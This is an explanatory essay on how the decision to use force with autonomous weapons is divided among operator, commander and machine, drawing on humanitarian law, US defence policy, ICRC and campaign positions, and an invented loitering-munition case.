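# Who decides when a military robot uses force: dividing the decision among operator, commander and machine

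## How armed forces decide to use force, and what a machine can take over

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Examples include a drone that circles over a battlefield until its sensors match a vehicle below to a stored description, and a gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than its crew could approve each shot. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its function. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence (AI), as the Turkish broadcaster Anews pointed out in November 2026, and a remotely piloted drone may leave every choice about force to its pilot.

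These weapons have opened a dispute over who should decide. The decision can lie with the operator, who activates, supervises or fires the weapon; with the commander, the officer who orders or authorises the attack and answers for the unit that carries it out; or with the machine. The machine decides in the sense that its software compares sensor data with criteria that engineers and officers chose beforehand, and the result determines whether the weapon strikes a particular vehicle that none of those people has seen.

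The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of treaties and customs that limit how parties fight a war. It already applies to such weapons, but governments have not settled whether the weapons also need rules of their own. Anews reported that governments at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 could not agree to start negotiating a binding instrument and gave a group of experts two more years to work on a text.

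### The decisions inside one attack

"The decision to use force" sounds like a single act. An attack is really a string of choices, and different people may make them hours or seconds apart:

1. Choosing the kind of target, for instance rocket launchers but not supply lorries. Governments and senior headquarters set the limits, and the commander who orders the attack picks within them.
2. Setting the area and the period in which the attack may happen. This is the commander's choice too.
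3. Finding a candidate. Scouts, drone pilots and sensor operators do this, sometimes with software that scans their video.
4. Identifying it as a lawful target and not something that merely resembles one. Usually the same people do it, with intelligence staff looking on if there is time.
5. Estimating the harm to civilians and weighing it against the military gain. In a planned strike the commander does this with staff officers and often a lawyer. In a hurried one it falls to whoever holds the power to approve.
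6. Approving the strike. The commander does so, or a subordinate to whom the commander has delegated that power.
7. Releasing the weapon, which is the job of the pilot, gunner or drone operator.
8. Calling the attack off. Anyone with the power to stop it may have to, on learning that something is wrong.

Military manuals divide the sequence differently. For targets that appear during an operation, the US Department of Defense (2018) lists the steps as find, fix, track, target and engage, and it puts the commander's decision and the assignment of forces in a separate, earlier phase. A commander can therefore commit weapons before anyone has located the vehicle they will hit. Italy, in a reservation to an older edition of alliance doctrine (NATO, 2016), places positive identification of such targets in the "fix" step. On that reading, software that takes over "fixing" both works out the coordinates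 and determines whether the thing there is an enemy.

A typical Ukrainian or Russian mission takes three to six people to fly one first-person-view drone, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Each drone has a pilot, supported by an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Much of the pressure to automate comes from needing so many people for each drone.

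Three legal rules apply across the list. Distinction allows attacks only against combatants, civilians taking direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm includes damage to civilian objects, meaning any property that is not a military objective. The rule of precautions in attack requires a party to take feasible steps to verify targets, reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack that proves unlawful. Distinction matters most in identification, and proportionality in the estimate of harm. The duty of precaution lasts until the weapon hits.

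### How authority passes down

No commander can approve every shot, so armed forces delegate the decision in advance. They do this mainly through rules of engagement, orders that specify when, against whom and on whose approval soldiers may use force. Brian Michelson, a retired US Army officer, wrote in The Strategy Bridge, an online journal, that it would be unwise to let a lieutenant use nuclear weapons and ineffective to make the president approve every pull of a rifleman's trigger. Between those extremes, the rules might let a battalion commander approve a strike on a vehicle in open country but require a higher headquarters to approve a strike beside a hospital.

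Headquarters also keep no-strike lists of places and objects that forces must not attack. According to one reservation in NATO (2016), a place or object may be listed for policy reasons alone, in which case attacking it would breach orders but not necessarily the law.

Air-defence units need something quicker than a written rulebook, so they use weapons-control states, which a headquarters can change with a brief order. As Michelson explains in The Strategy Bridge, "weapons hold" lets a crew fire only when fired upon, "weapons tight" lets it fire at what it has positively identified as enemy, and "weapons free" lets it fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. The step from tight to free reverses the burden of proof, because the crew may now shoot at an unidentified aircraft that it previously had to spare. Michelson proposes similar settings for armed robots, so that a commander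 could widen or narrow a machine's freedom to suit the mission and the number of civilians nearby. "Weapons free" may suit airspace without civil traffic, but on a road full of lorries it would conflict with the rule of distinction, which applies under every control state.

Soldiers do not get the right of self-defence from their commander in this way. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which does not limit this right, they may use necessary and proportional force, including deadly force, to defend personnel against an attack that is under way or imminent. ("Proportional" here refers to how much force the threat calls for, not to the weighing of civilian harm.) Belgium entered a reservation to the NATO text to insist that the law of armed conflict still applies in self-defence. Because of this right, a crew may shoot back even under "weapons hold". The right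 does not extend to an uncrewed munition sent out to look for targets.

### Authority, control and responsibility

Decision authority is the recognised power to make a given choice in an attack, such as approving a target or calling off a strike. Control is the practical ability to make the weapon do something or stop. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, a White House order of June 2026 on AI in national security, defines "controllability" similarly, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Responsibility means being the one others can rightly blame, punish or hold liable for a decision.

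A person can have authority, control or responsibility without having the others. An operator ordered to abort any strike near civilians has the authority to do so, but loses control if enemy jamming cuts the radio link. A technician at the ground station may be able to redirect a drone without having the authority to. A commander who lets a lieutenant approve targets delegates the decision but remains responsible for it. US Army Regulation 600-20, which Michelson quotes in The Strategy Bridge, makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". This rule covers what commanders answer for to their superiors. It leaves open whether a court could convict a commander for a machine's error.

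The White House's June memorandum defines the chain of command as a designated succession of individuals through which authority, direction and control run. Under that definition, software can carry out a decision, and even settle it in practice, without holding a place in the chain.

### Classes of weapon and the three loops

The most widely cited definitions of autonomous weapons come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is.

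A semi-autonomous weapon, once active, engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still handle tasks such as finding and identifying possible targets, ranking them, timing the shot and guiding the weapon to its target. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further operator input. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let the operator stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable.

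The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not, because it could fit any number of vehicles that nobody has yet seen. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive leaves unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

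Public debate mostly uses different terms. A person is in the loop when they must approve each attack, on the loop when they can stop an attack, and out of the loop when they can do neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs these terms with semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The pairing is handy, but it has fed a misunderstanding about what American policy requires. In 2021 the general in charge of Army Futures Command said that a human had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human, and a news outlet reported this as official policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the report was wrong and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Defense Department's policy.

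The policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this as requiring human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander's judgement before launch could satisfy that standard. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review. The White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of June 2026, but no new text appears to have been published, so the 2023 definitions remain in use.

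Decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to a person who must approve them, fall outside these classes because the directive covers only weapon systems. CSIS objects that a program that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike would be selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense, whatever weapon is used, and wants the definition to include it. As long as a person must approve each strike, however, a human is in the loop, at least formally.

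### What is in use, and what is not public

Air defence is the oldest settled case for letting a machine fire. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from its senior review when they protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to handle. The exemption covers only weapons that fire at materiel, such as missiles and aircraft, and not at people. The commander decides whether to turn on the automatic mode, the machine selects which incoming objects to fire at, and the operator watches and can override it. Accidents have happened under this arrangement.

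The SGR-A1 is a sentry gun designed to fire at people, which Samsung Techwin and Korea University developed for the border between the two Koreas. Sources disagree about whether it can fire automatically. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic firing mode, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not fire automatically at the figures they detect. South Korea keeps the project secret, and outsiders do not know how many guns it has deployed.

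Loitering munitions, drones with a warhead that circle over an area until they dive into a target, cover nearly the whole scale of autonomy. Just Security places several of them on it. Israel's Harpy could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, which arguably made it autonomous by the American definition. A working radar is easier to recognise than a lorry because it emits a signal. Anduril, an American manufacturer, markets its Altius drones with the operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. The hardware could run as an autonomous weapon, but the rules of use make it semi-autonomous. A 2021 United Nations report described how the Turkish Kargu-2 was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted alone, which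 the manufacturer disputes.

Many newer drones take over only the final part of an attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could continue to the aircraft after losing the radio signal, according to Just Security. If the link failed, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could also pursue a target the pilot had chosen. In these cases the machine takes over release and guidance, and once the link is down, no one can call off the strike.

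The strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon in offensive use is Russia's V2U. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as a loitering munition that can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, and Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025. CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but some pages later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U's full autonomy is plausible but unproven, since the main account comes from Russia's opponent in the war. Narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, are routine in Ukraine.

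Software that supports targeting is also widely used. Ukraine runs much of its drone war through Delta, which combines drone video, satellite images and civilian reports into one picture and helps tell friendly forces from enemy ones. According to CSIS, in March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which is used for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme with its own budget line.

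American officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service notes, although Congress now requires a yearly report on their approval and deployment. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the 10 identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. If officials do not know this about their own projects, an outsider is unlikely to be able to establish how far a person was involved in a given strike, and Anews cautions that public information does not always show it.

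### The launcher case

Consider an invented attack, with numbers chosen for convenience. A battalion commander orders six loitering munitions to hunt rocket-launcher vehicles in a 5 km by 5 km area for 40 minutes. The area contains 300 civilian lorries, a protected monastery and 10 launchers, one of which is in the monastery courtyard. One munition strikes a grain lorry and kills three farm workers.

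"Rocket-launcher vehicles" is a type of target and not a specific group, so the American definitions would class the munitions by what happens after launch. If an operator selects each vehicle, they are semi-autonomous. If they select vehicles themselves, they are autonomous, and operator-supervised as well if someone can stop them. The exemption for defending bases and ships would not apply to a hunt like this one. The same six munitions can thus serve under any of three divisions of authority:

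| Decision | The operator decides each attack | The commander decides in advance | The machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Area and period | Commander | Commander | Commander sets the outer limits; software chooses where to search within them |
| Finding | Software, with the operator watching | Software | Software |
| Identifying | Operator, from the video | Software, using a target profile that the commander accepted before launch | Software |
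| Estimating civilian harm | Operator, for each vehicle | Commander, once, for the whole area and all 40 minutes | Software, for each vehicle |
| Approving | Operator | Commander, by ordering the launch | Software |
| Releasing (starting the dive) | Operator | Software, when a vehicle fits the profile | Software |
| Calling off | Operator | Operator or commander, if the link holds | Software, and a person only if the design keeps one on the loop |

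Under every division, a person starts the hunt and says what it is for. If the operator decided, they saw the grain lorry on a screen, mistook it for a launcher, perhaps because the software had marked it as one, and approved the strike. If the commander decided, nobody looked at that lorry. The commander had judged before launch that the profile was good enough, and the lorries few enough, for the attack to go ahead. To a witness on the road, this would look the same as an attack in which the machine decides, because in both cases a munition dives at a vehicle that no person has examined. The difference is that the commander weighed the risk to civilians in general terms and ahead of time, while the machine's software assessed it for that lorry at that moment, or failed to register the three workers at all.

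An operator who sees on the screen that the launcher is in the monastery courtyard can hold back and ask a superior. A commander who decides in advance has to do so without knowing that the launcher is there. The commander could, for example, ban strikes within a set distance of the monastery and accept that any launcher inside that area will survive. A machine that made the decision would have to recognise the building, establish that it is protected and weigh its loss against the value of destroying one launcher, unless its designers had barred it from striking there.

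## The view that the operator should decide each attack

The case for leaving the decision to operators starts from their view of the target just before the strike and runs in four steps:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on facts at the moment of the strike.
2. Weighing those facts takes human judgement.
3. The person watching the target is best placed to judge.
4. So that person must approve each attack.

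The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) defended the strictest version of this view in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*. He argued that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate "in each and every case". Under that rule, no weapon could pick its own targets after launch. The main campaigns against autonomous weapons agree that people must weigh the facts but do not demand approval for every strike.

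### The argument step by step

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how quickly a target's legal status can change. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a soldier can turn from a lawful target into a protected person within seconds, for example by surrendering or passing out from a wound. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry troops is a military objective only for the length of the trip. Other objects change status much less. Tanks, warships, military radars and missiles are "military objectives by nature", and a tank that was a lawful target at noon very likely still is at 12.40. The claim that the facts can change quickly is therefore strong for people and lorries but weak for a missile in flight.

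Weighing the facts is hard to reduce to a formula. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from an army base. A thief out for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who is helping the enemy loses that protection while the theft lasts. A camera could record the same movements in both cases. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look like one about to shoulder it. Governments also disagree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to talk.

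Proportionality raises the same difficulty. *Killer Robots*, published in April 2013 by the British campaign group Article 36, points out that nobody can specify when civilian harm becomes "excessive". Commanders make a moral judgement, and the law develops as people argue over such judgements and choose to comply. Article 36 thought that handing these judgements to machines would change the law itself, because compliance means little if a machine could not have chosen otherwise.

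All this shows that a person must judge, but not which person or when. The ICRC itself concludes that commanders can make the judgement before they activate a weapon, provided they restrict it tightly enough to foresee every strike it might carry out. The case for having the operator decide each attack therefore also depends on the claim that whoever is watching the target is best placed to judge.

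The operator has the most recent view of the target. Attackers must keep gathering information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and the ICRC does not consider instructions issued beforehand a sufficient precaution on their own. A commander who approves the launcher hunt at noon knows what the area looked like then, but an operator watching a vehicle at 12.35 may see people climbing down from it with sacks of grain.

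Most defenders of the view think an operator at the screen also needs time to think, suitable training and enough information, and must answer for the result. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

### Dignity and the duty to refuse

If software judged targets better than operators do, much of this reasoning would be weaker. The dignity argument, that nobody should be killed by a process that cannot understand what killing is, would still apply. A person deciding whether to kill can understand that the target has a life to lose and may hold back for that reason, whereas software that matches a shape and a heat pattern to a stored profile has no such understanding.

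Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, traces the argument to writers including Asaro, Bonnie Docherty in Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, and Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing. For Heyns (2017), the problem is that the on-board computer chooses the victim and the moment, even though people remain in the wider loop. *Crimes of Dispassion* goes further, arguing that autonomous killing dehumanises both its targets and the people who carry it out, because routine and official authorisation wear down the moral restraint of those who kill.

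Sharkey names Birnbacher and Pop among the critics who doubt that the argument should rely so heavily on dignity. One difficulty is that an artillery shell understands nothing either. Defenders can reply that a gunner chose where and when the shell would land, whereas an autonomous weapon's software selects the victim. This reply works for a gunner who can see the target, but less well for one who shells a grid square at night and knows nothing about the people in it. The dignity argument therefore either condemns much of ordinary warfare or assumes that it is especially bad for a machine to single a person out. Many people feel that it is, but this is a moral conviction that no accuracy test could confirm or refute.

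The argument also applies to weapons that target objects, though those who use it sometimes don't extend it that far. A munition that selects a rocket launcher as its target also kills the launcher's crew, without anyone having considered them. Asaro's rule would protect that crew, but a rule against machines that target people would not.

Soldiers have a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to the person receiving it, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a soldier who carries out such an order cannot use the superior's command as a defence. If the operator in the launcher case reports that a vehicle is a grain lorry with three farm workers in it, and the commander orders the strike anyway, the operator must refuse. If the commander decides in advance,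 the only order anyone receives is to launch six munitions into an area, which is not obviously criminal, and no one can refuse the strike when the lorry comes into view.

The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders is a good reason to keep a person close to the strike, but a weaker reason to require that person's approval, because someone on the loop could also refuse to let an attack continue. The duty also covers only flagrant cases. Lawyers could disagree about whether destroying one launcher justifies damaging the monastery around it, so an order to strike the courtyard would probably not be manifestly unlawful.

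### What "meaningful human control" means

The phrase most people now attach to this view came from Article 36, a year after Asaro's article. British ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet a 2011 doctrine note from their own defence ministry described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step". The note called this "entirely legal" if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 responded by calling for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements:

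- Information: the operator and the attack's planners know the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, immediately and later.
- Action: a human operator does something positive to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

Article 36's standard is still looser than Asaro's rule, because it accepts that one attack may include several target objects. In its view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the context and the effects. Six munitions sent at a column of launchers on an empty road might pass that test even though nobody approved each dive, but the hunt among 300 civilian lorries would fail it.

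Delegations from 87 countries attended the first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. But people were already using the phrase without "over individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that people could take the shortened version to mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack. An officer who decides where to switch a weapon on controls the weapon system without controlling any particular attack. Article 36 (2016) acknowledged that different actors had used the phrase differently.

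In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful control, adapting a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that people can trace any outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and use who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

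An attack can meet both conditions without an operator approving any strike. Suppose a commander sends the six munitions against launchers on an empty salt flat. The target profile reliably separates launchers from lorries, and the munitions break off if they detect another vehicle or a person on foot nearby. Their behaviour follows the commander's reasons, which are to destroy launchers and spare bystanders, so the attack meets the tracking condition. The commander has studied the test results, knows how the profile can fail and accepts responsibility for mistakes, so the attack also meets the tracing condition.

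Conversely, an operator can approve every strike and still lack meaningful control. Suppose the software labels the grain lorry a launcher, and an operator with a blurred picture clicks "approve" after three seconds. The reasons for sparing farm workers had no effect on what happened, so tracking fails. If no one in the chain understood how the software goes wrong, tracing fails too. Two people can therefore both insist on meaningful human control and disagree about whether the operator or the commander should decide.

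### What the campaigns and the Red Cross ask for

Human Rights Watch has come closer to the strict view than any other large campaigning organisation. Its *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) called for humans to control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and for a ban on fully autonomous weapons as the only way to ensure such control.

By contrast, the demands campaigners made in 2026 do not include an operator's approval for every strike. In November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The coalition wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, and it wants rules on meaningful human control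 for the rest.

In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to government experts in Geneva, the Stop Killer Robots coalition says that control requires users to adequately understand a weapon's effects in the place where they use it. The coalition thinks that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones, many of which it considers uncontrollable. It also argues that developers can reduce algorithmic bias but never eliminate it, and that a ban on weapons that target people would prevent biased automated killing. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition complained that the talks had come to focus on compliance with existing law at the expense of the broader importance of human control.

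The ICRC's proposals are more exact. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), dated August, responds to the draft text under discussion in Geneva. (CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that hosts the talks.) The ICRC wants governments to keep the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It then proposes two additions:

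- a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents people;
- a rule restricting the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

An earlier draft contained the second rule, but the later one does not. The ICRC defends the rule with the example of a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and only civilians in the afternoon. The ICRC repeated its demands after the November conference, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

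In its longer position paper, the ICRC also asks for limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many targets it attacks. It wants such weapons used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Users should be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", and where they cannot, it must destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC thus wants users to have the right to intervene where the technology allows it, but does not ask that they approve each strike. It stated in June 2026 that it did not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

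The ICRC shares many of the strict view's premises but rejects its conclusion because of how it defines an attack. It counts each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, but holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon. A person must therefore make the assessment beforehand, and the restrictions exist to make that assessment possible. In the launcher case, the ICRC's rules would forbid letting the munitions choose their own targets, because of the lorries and the monastery, but could allow it on an empty salt flat.

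### Where approval of each strike breaks down

The best-known difficulty with this view is speed. If a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away flying at 300 metres a second, the missile will arrive in 50 seconds. A trained operator might approve one interception in that time, but could hardly approve eight at once. An anti-tank rocket fired from 150 metres away at the same speed arrives in half a second, before its target's crew could react.

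Defenders of operator control usually answer by exempting defence against objects. This exemption follows from the argument's premises as well as from necessity. An incoming missile has no civilian status to lose or regain, it cannot surrender, and no one is on board. Interceptors can still hit the wrong aircraft or drop debris on a town, so a person has to decide when to switch on the automatic mode. Like the Pentagon's exemption from senior review, this one must depend on what the weapon fires at. Otherwise it would also cover a sentry gun that protects a base by shooting at people.

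For attacks on the ground, the better answer is to slow down. Suppose software marks 40 vehicles during the 40-minute launcher hunt and an operator needs two minutes to examine each. That is 80 minutes of work, enough to keep two operators busy throughout. If half the vehicles turn up in the first ten minutes, checking them as they appear takes four operators. The commander can find more people, send fewer munitions, or accept that some launchers will get away. This answer has some support in law. The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may require an attacker to use a weapon that lets a person intervene, where feasible, instead of one that strikes too fast for anyone to stop. But people may also die because of the delay if a launcher drives off during the check and fires another salvo.

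Jamming is a harder problem because the enemy controls it. If the operators lose the radio link ten minutes into the hunt, a strict rule requires the munitions to stop attacking, and the remaining 30 minutes are wasted. A defender of the rule can accept this because munitions that have stopped attacking won't kill farm workers. An army whose opponent follows no such rule will find it a serious disadvantage. Operators can also approve a specific vehicle before the link fails and let the munition finish the attack, as some drones in Ukraine already do. The operator then still approves the attack but can't call it off once the link is lost.

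The operator's view of the target is also often poor. The operator watches a sensor image, perhaps a thermal one in which a lorry carrying pipes resembles a launcher. Headquarters may have information the operator lacks, such as a no-strike list showing the monastery or a report that farmers are moving grain that day. The operator also may not know how much one launcher matters to the battle, which is half of the proportionality calculation. So the claim that the operator is best placed to decide holds for recent changes at the target, such as people climbing out of a vehicle, but much less for the wider situation. Article 36 implicitly accepts this by requiring that both operators and planners have contextual information. That requirement points towards a shared decision, with the operator's approval as one necessary part.

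### Weapons that a strict rule would exclude

Several weapons in service already select targets without an operator's approval. The ICRC lists close-in defences on ships, active protection systems, mines, sensor-fused munitions and certain loitering munitions. It says users supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with mines the notable exception. Under Asaro's standard, being able to intervene would not be enough where lives are at stake. The table applies the stricter rule that an operator must approve every engagement, first with no exemptions and then with one for defence against missiles and other projectiles.

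| Weapon or mode of use | What selects the target | Compatible with approval of every strike? | Compatible with the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Software, among incoming missiles | No | Yes |
| Active protection system on a tank | Software, among incoming rockets | No | Yes |
| Sensor-fused artillery munition | Sensors that scan the ground for vehicles | No | No |
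| Anti-vehicle mine | A fuse that a passing vehicle triggers | No | No |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars, such as the Harpy | Software that recognises radar signals | No | No |
| Drone that finishes an approved attack after losing its link | The operator, before the link fails | Yes, if approval need not remain revocable | Same |

Requiring the operator to decide each attack would also prohibit anti-personnel mines, though the 1997 mine ban treaty already bans them for the states that have joined it. The requirement would prohibit Russia's V2U drone as well, if Ukrainian intelligence describes it correctly. For some weapons, it would prohibit only automatic use, and crews could keep them and fire them manually.

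A drone that has lost its link to the operator is the hardest case to classify. The duty to cancel an attack that proves unlawful is a reason to let the operator withdraw approval until impact. But the law requires only what is feasible, and artillery shells cannot be recalled after firing either.

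## The view that the commander should decide in advance

Supporters of this view point to how armies already fight. An artillery officer who orders fire on a crossroads does not see the shells land. A colonel who sends a company to clear a village lets its captain choose which house to enter first, and a pilot who fires a homing missile at a ship usually cannot take the shot back. In each case, someone with recognised authority sets the purpose and limits beforehand, and the rest happens without further orders. By this reasoning, an autonomous munition that stays within its limits is carrying out the commander's decision, not making its own.

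Homing missiles are the closest comparison. The Department of Defense classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, although some of them lock on to a target only after launch. The classification relies on crews following procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on. If a ferry has sailed into view by then, the missile may hit it instead. An officer who fires such a missile already takes the risk that it will find the wrong target, and a commander who sends out six loitering munitions takes a larger risk of the same kind.

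The commander has a legal adviser, the wider information held at headquarters and, in a planned attack, hours to think. International case law measures proportionality by the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) argues that training can speed up a soldier's reflexes but not careful reasoning. She describes three situations in which a person monitoring events live is of little use: when a swarm has too many machines to watch, when a cyber-defence system reacts too fast, and when an undersea drone does so little for weeks that its overseer's attention drifts. Any careful thinking about what these machines do has to happen beforehand.

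The comparisons with existing practice have a weakness, though, because an autonomous munition chooses among vehicles with no more understanding than a shell has. A shell is predictable because it chooses nothing, while a captain chooses using human judgement and must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Supporters can try to repair the argument by restricting the machine until it is nearly as predictable as a shell, which is roughly what Devitt proposes. Or they can try to build a machine that a commander can rely on somewhat as they would rely on a captain, which is the aim of a group of Australian researchers who took up her phrase in 2026.

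### Advance control directives

Devitt borrows her model from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to state which treatments they would refuse once they can no longer speak for themselves. She asks whether a commander could similarly authorise a machine's actions in advance, for a period when nobody will be able to step in. She proposes a long process of advance control planning that produces a signed document, the advance control directive.

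The planning follows eight functions of command that Martin van Creveld set out in his 1985 book *Command in War*:

1. Staff gather what they know about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather. This becomes the baseline.
2. They build a digital model of the battlefield in which they can run simulations.
3. A team made up of the commander, lawyers, engineers, decision scientists, and specialists in simulation and operations works through possible scenarios. They slow fast events down until people can examine each choice, and speed slow ones up until people can stay interested.
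4. They compare ways of reaching the objective and decide which of them the machine may use.
5. They settle the options open to the machine and the conditions that trigger each one.
6. They set the sequence of actions.
7. They write the orders and check in simulation that the machine receives and interprets them properly.
8. They use the results to adjust the limits.

After launch, the machine compares what its sensors detect with the baseline and the scenarios, and takes the actions the directive authorises for that situation. It keeps a record and sends it to the commander once communications resume.

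Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain and leaves the specifics to each state. The right-hand column below shows invented entries for the launcher case.

| Content of the directive | Possible entry for the launcher hunt |
|---|---|
| Description of the weapon | Six munitions with thermal cameras; the software sometimes confuses pipe lorries with launchers |
| Assurances about the setting | Dry weather only; no strikes if fog comes down |
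| Authorised missions and limits | Rocket launchers, inside the 5 km square, from 12.00 to 12.40 |
| Legal and policy framework | Rules of engagement; no-strike list, including the monastery |
| Commander's goals and appetite for risk | Let a launcher escape sooner than strike a doubtful vehicle |
| Lines of responsibility | Manufacturer for the functions it designed; commander for the behaviour the directive authorises |
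| Safety procedures | Disarm and come down on open ground when time runs out |
| Damaged or lost equipment | Report where each unexploded munition fell |
| Records | Keep an image of every vehicle examined |

The officer who signs a directive would need to know the weapon thoroughly. Devitt suggests, as a general rule, that the officer's superior should understand each directive in summary and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. She expects the first directive for a new weapon to take a lot of work and later ones to draw on a library of earlier documents.

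She claims only that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification so that others can scrutinise it. She does not endorse any specific use. Her less controversial examples are robots that look for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic defence against cyberattack. The 300 lorries make the launcher hunt harder than any of these.

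Devitt also reports a serious problem with her own model. Advance care directives have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, but much evidence shows that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A dying patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations with doctors go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt thinks armed forces should take this evidence seriously, since they plan for conditions at least as confusing. She replies that people can limit a machine more easily than a hospital can limit an illness. A commander can choose to authorise only the few functions that the staff can plan for, and the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

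That reply also counts against advance directives, because a machine that can't depart from its instructions will keep following an authorisation that events have made out of date. The medical comparison is also flawed because a patient signs for their own body, while the commander signs for farm workers who have never heard of the directive. Devitt accepts that commanders run less physical risk than patients, and points to the moral injury and legal liability they may face if the machine does harm. These risks give commanders reason to take care, but they don't supply the consent that makes a patient's directive binding.

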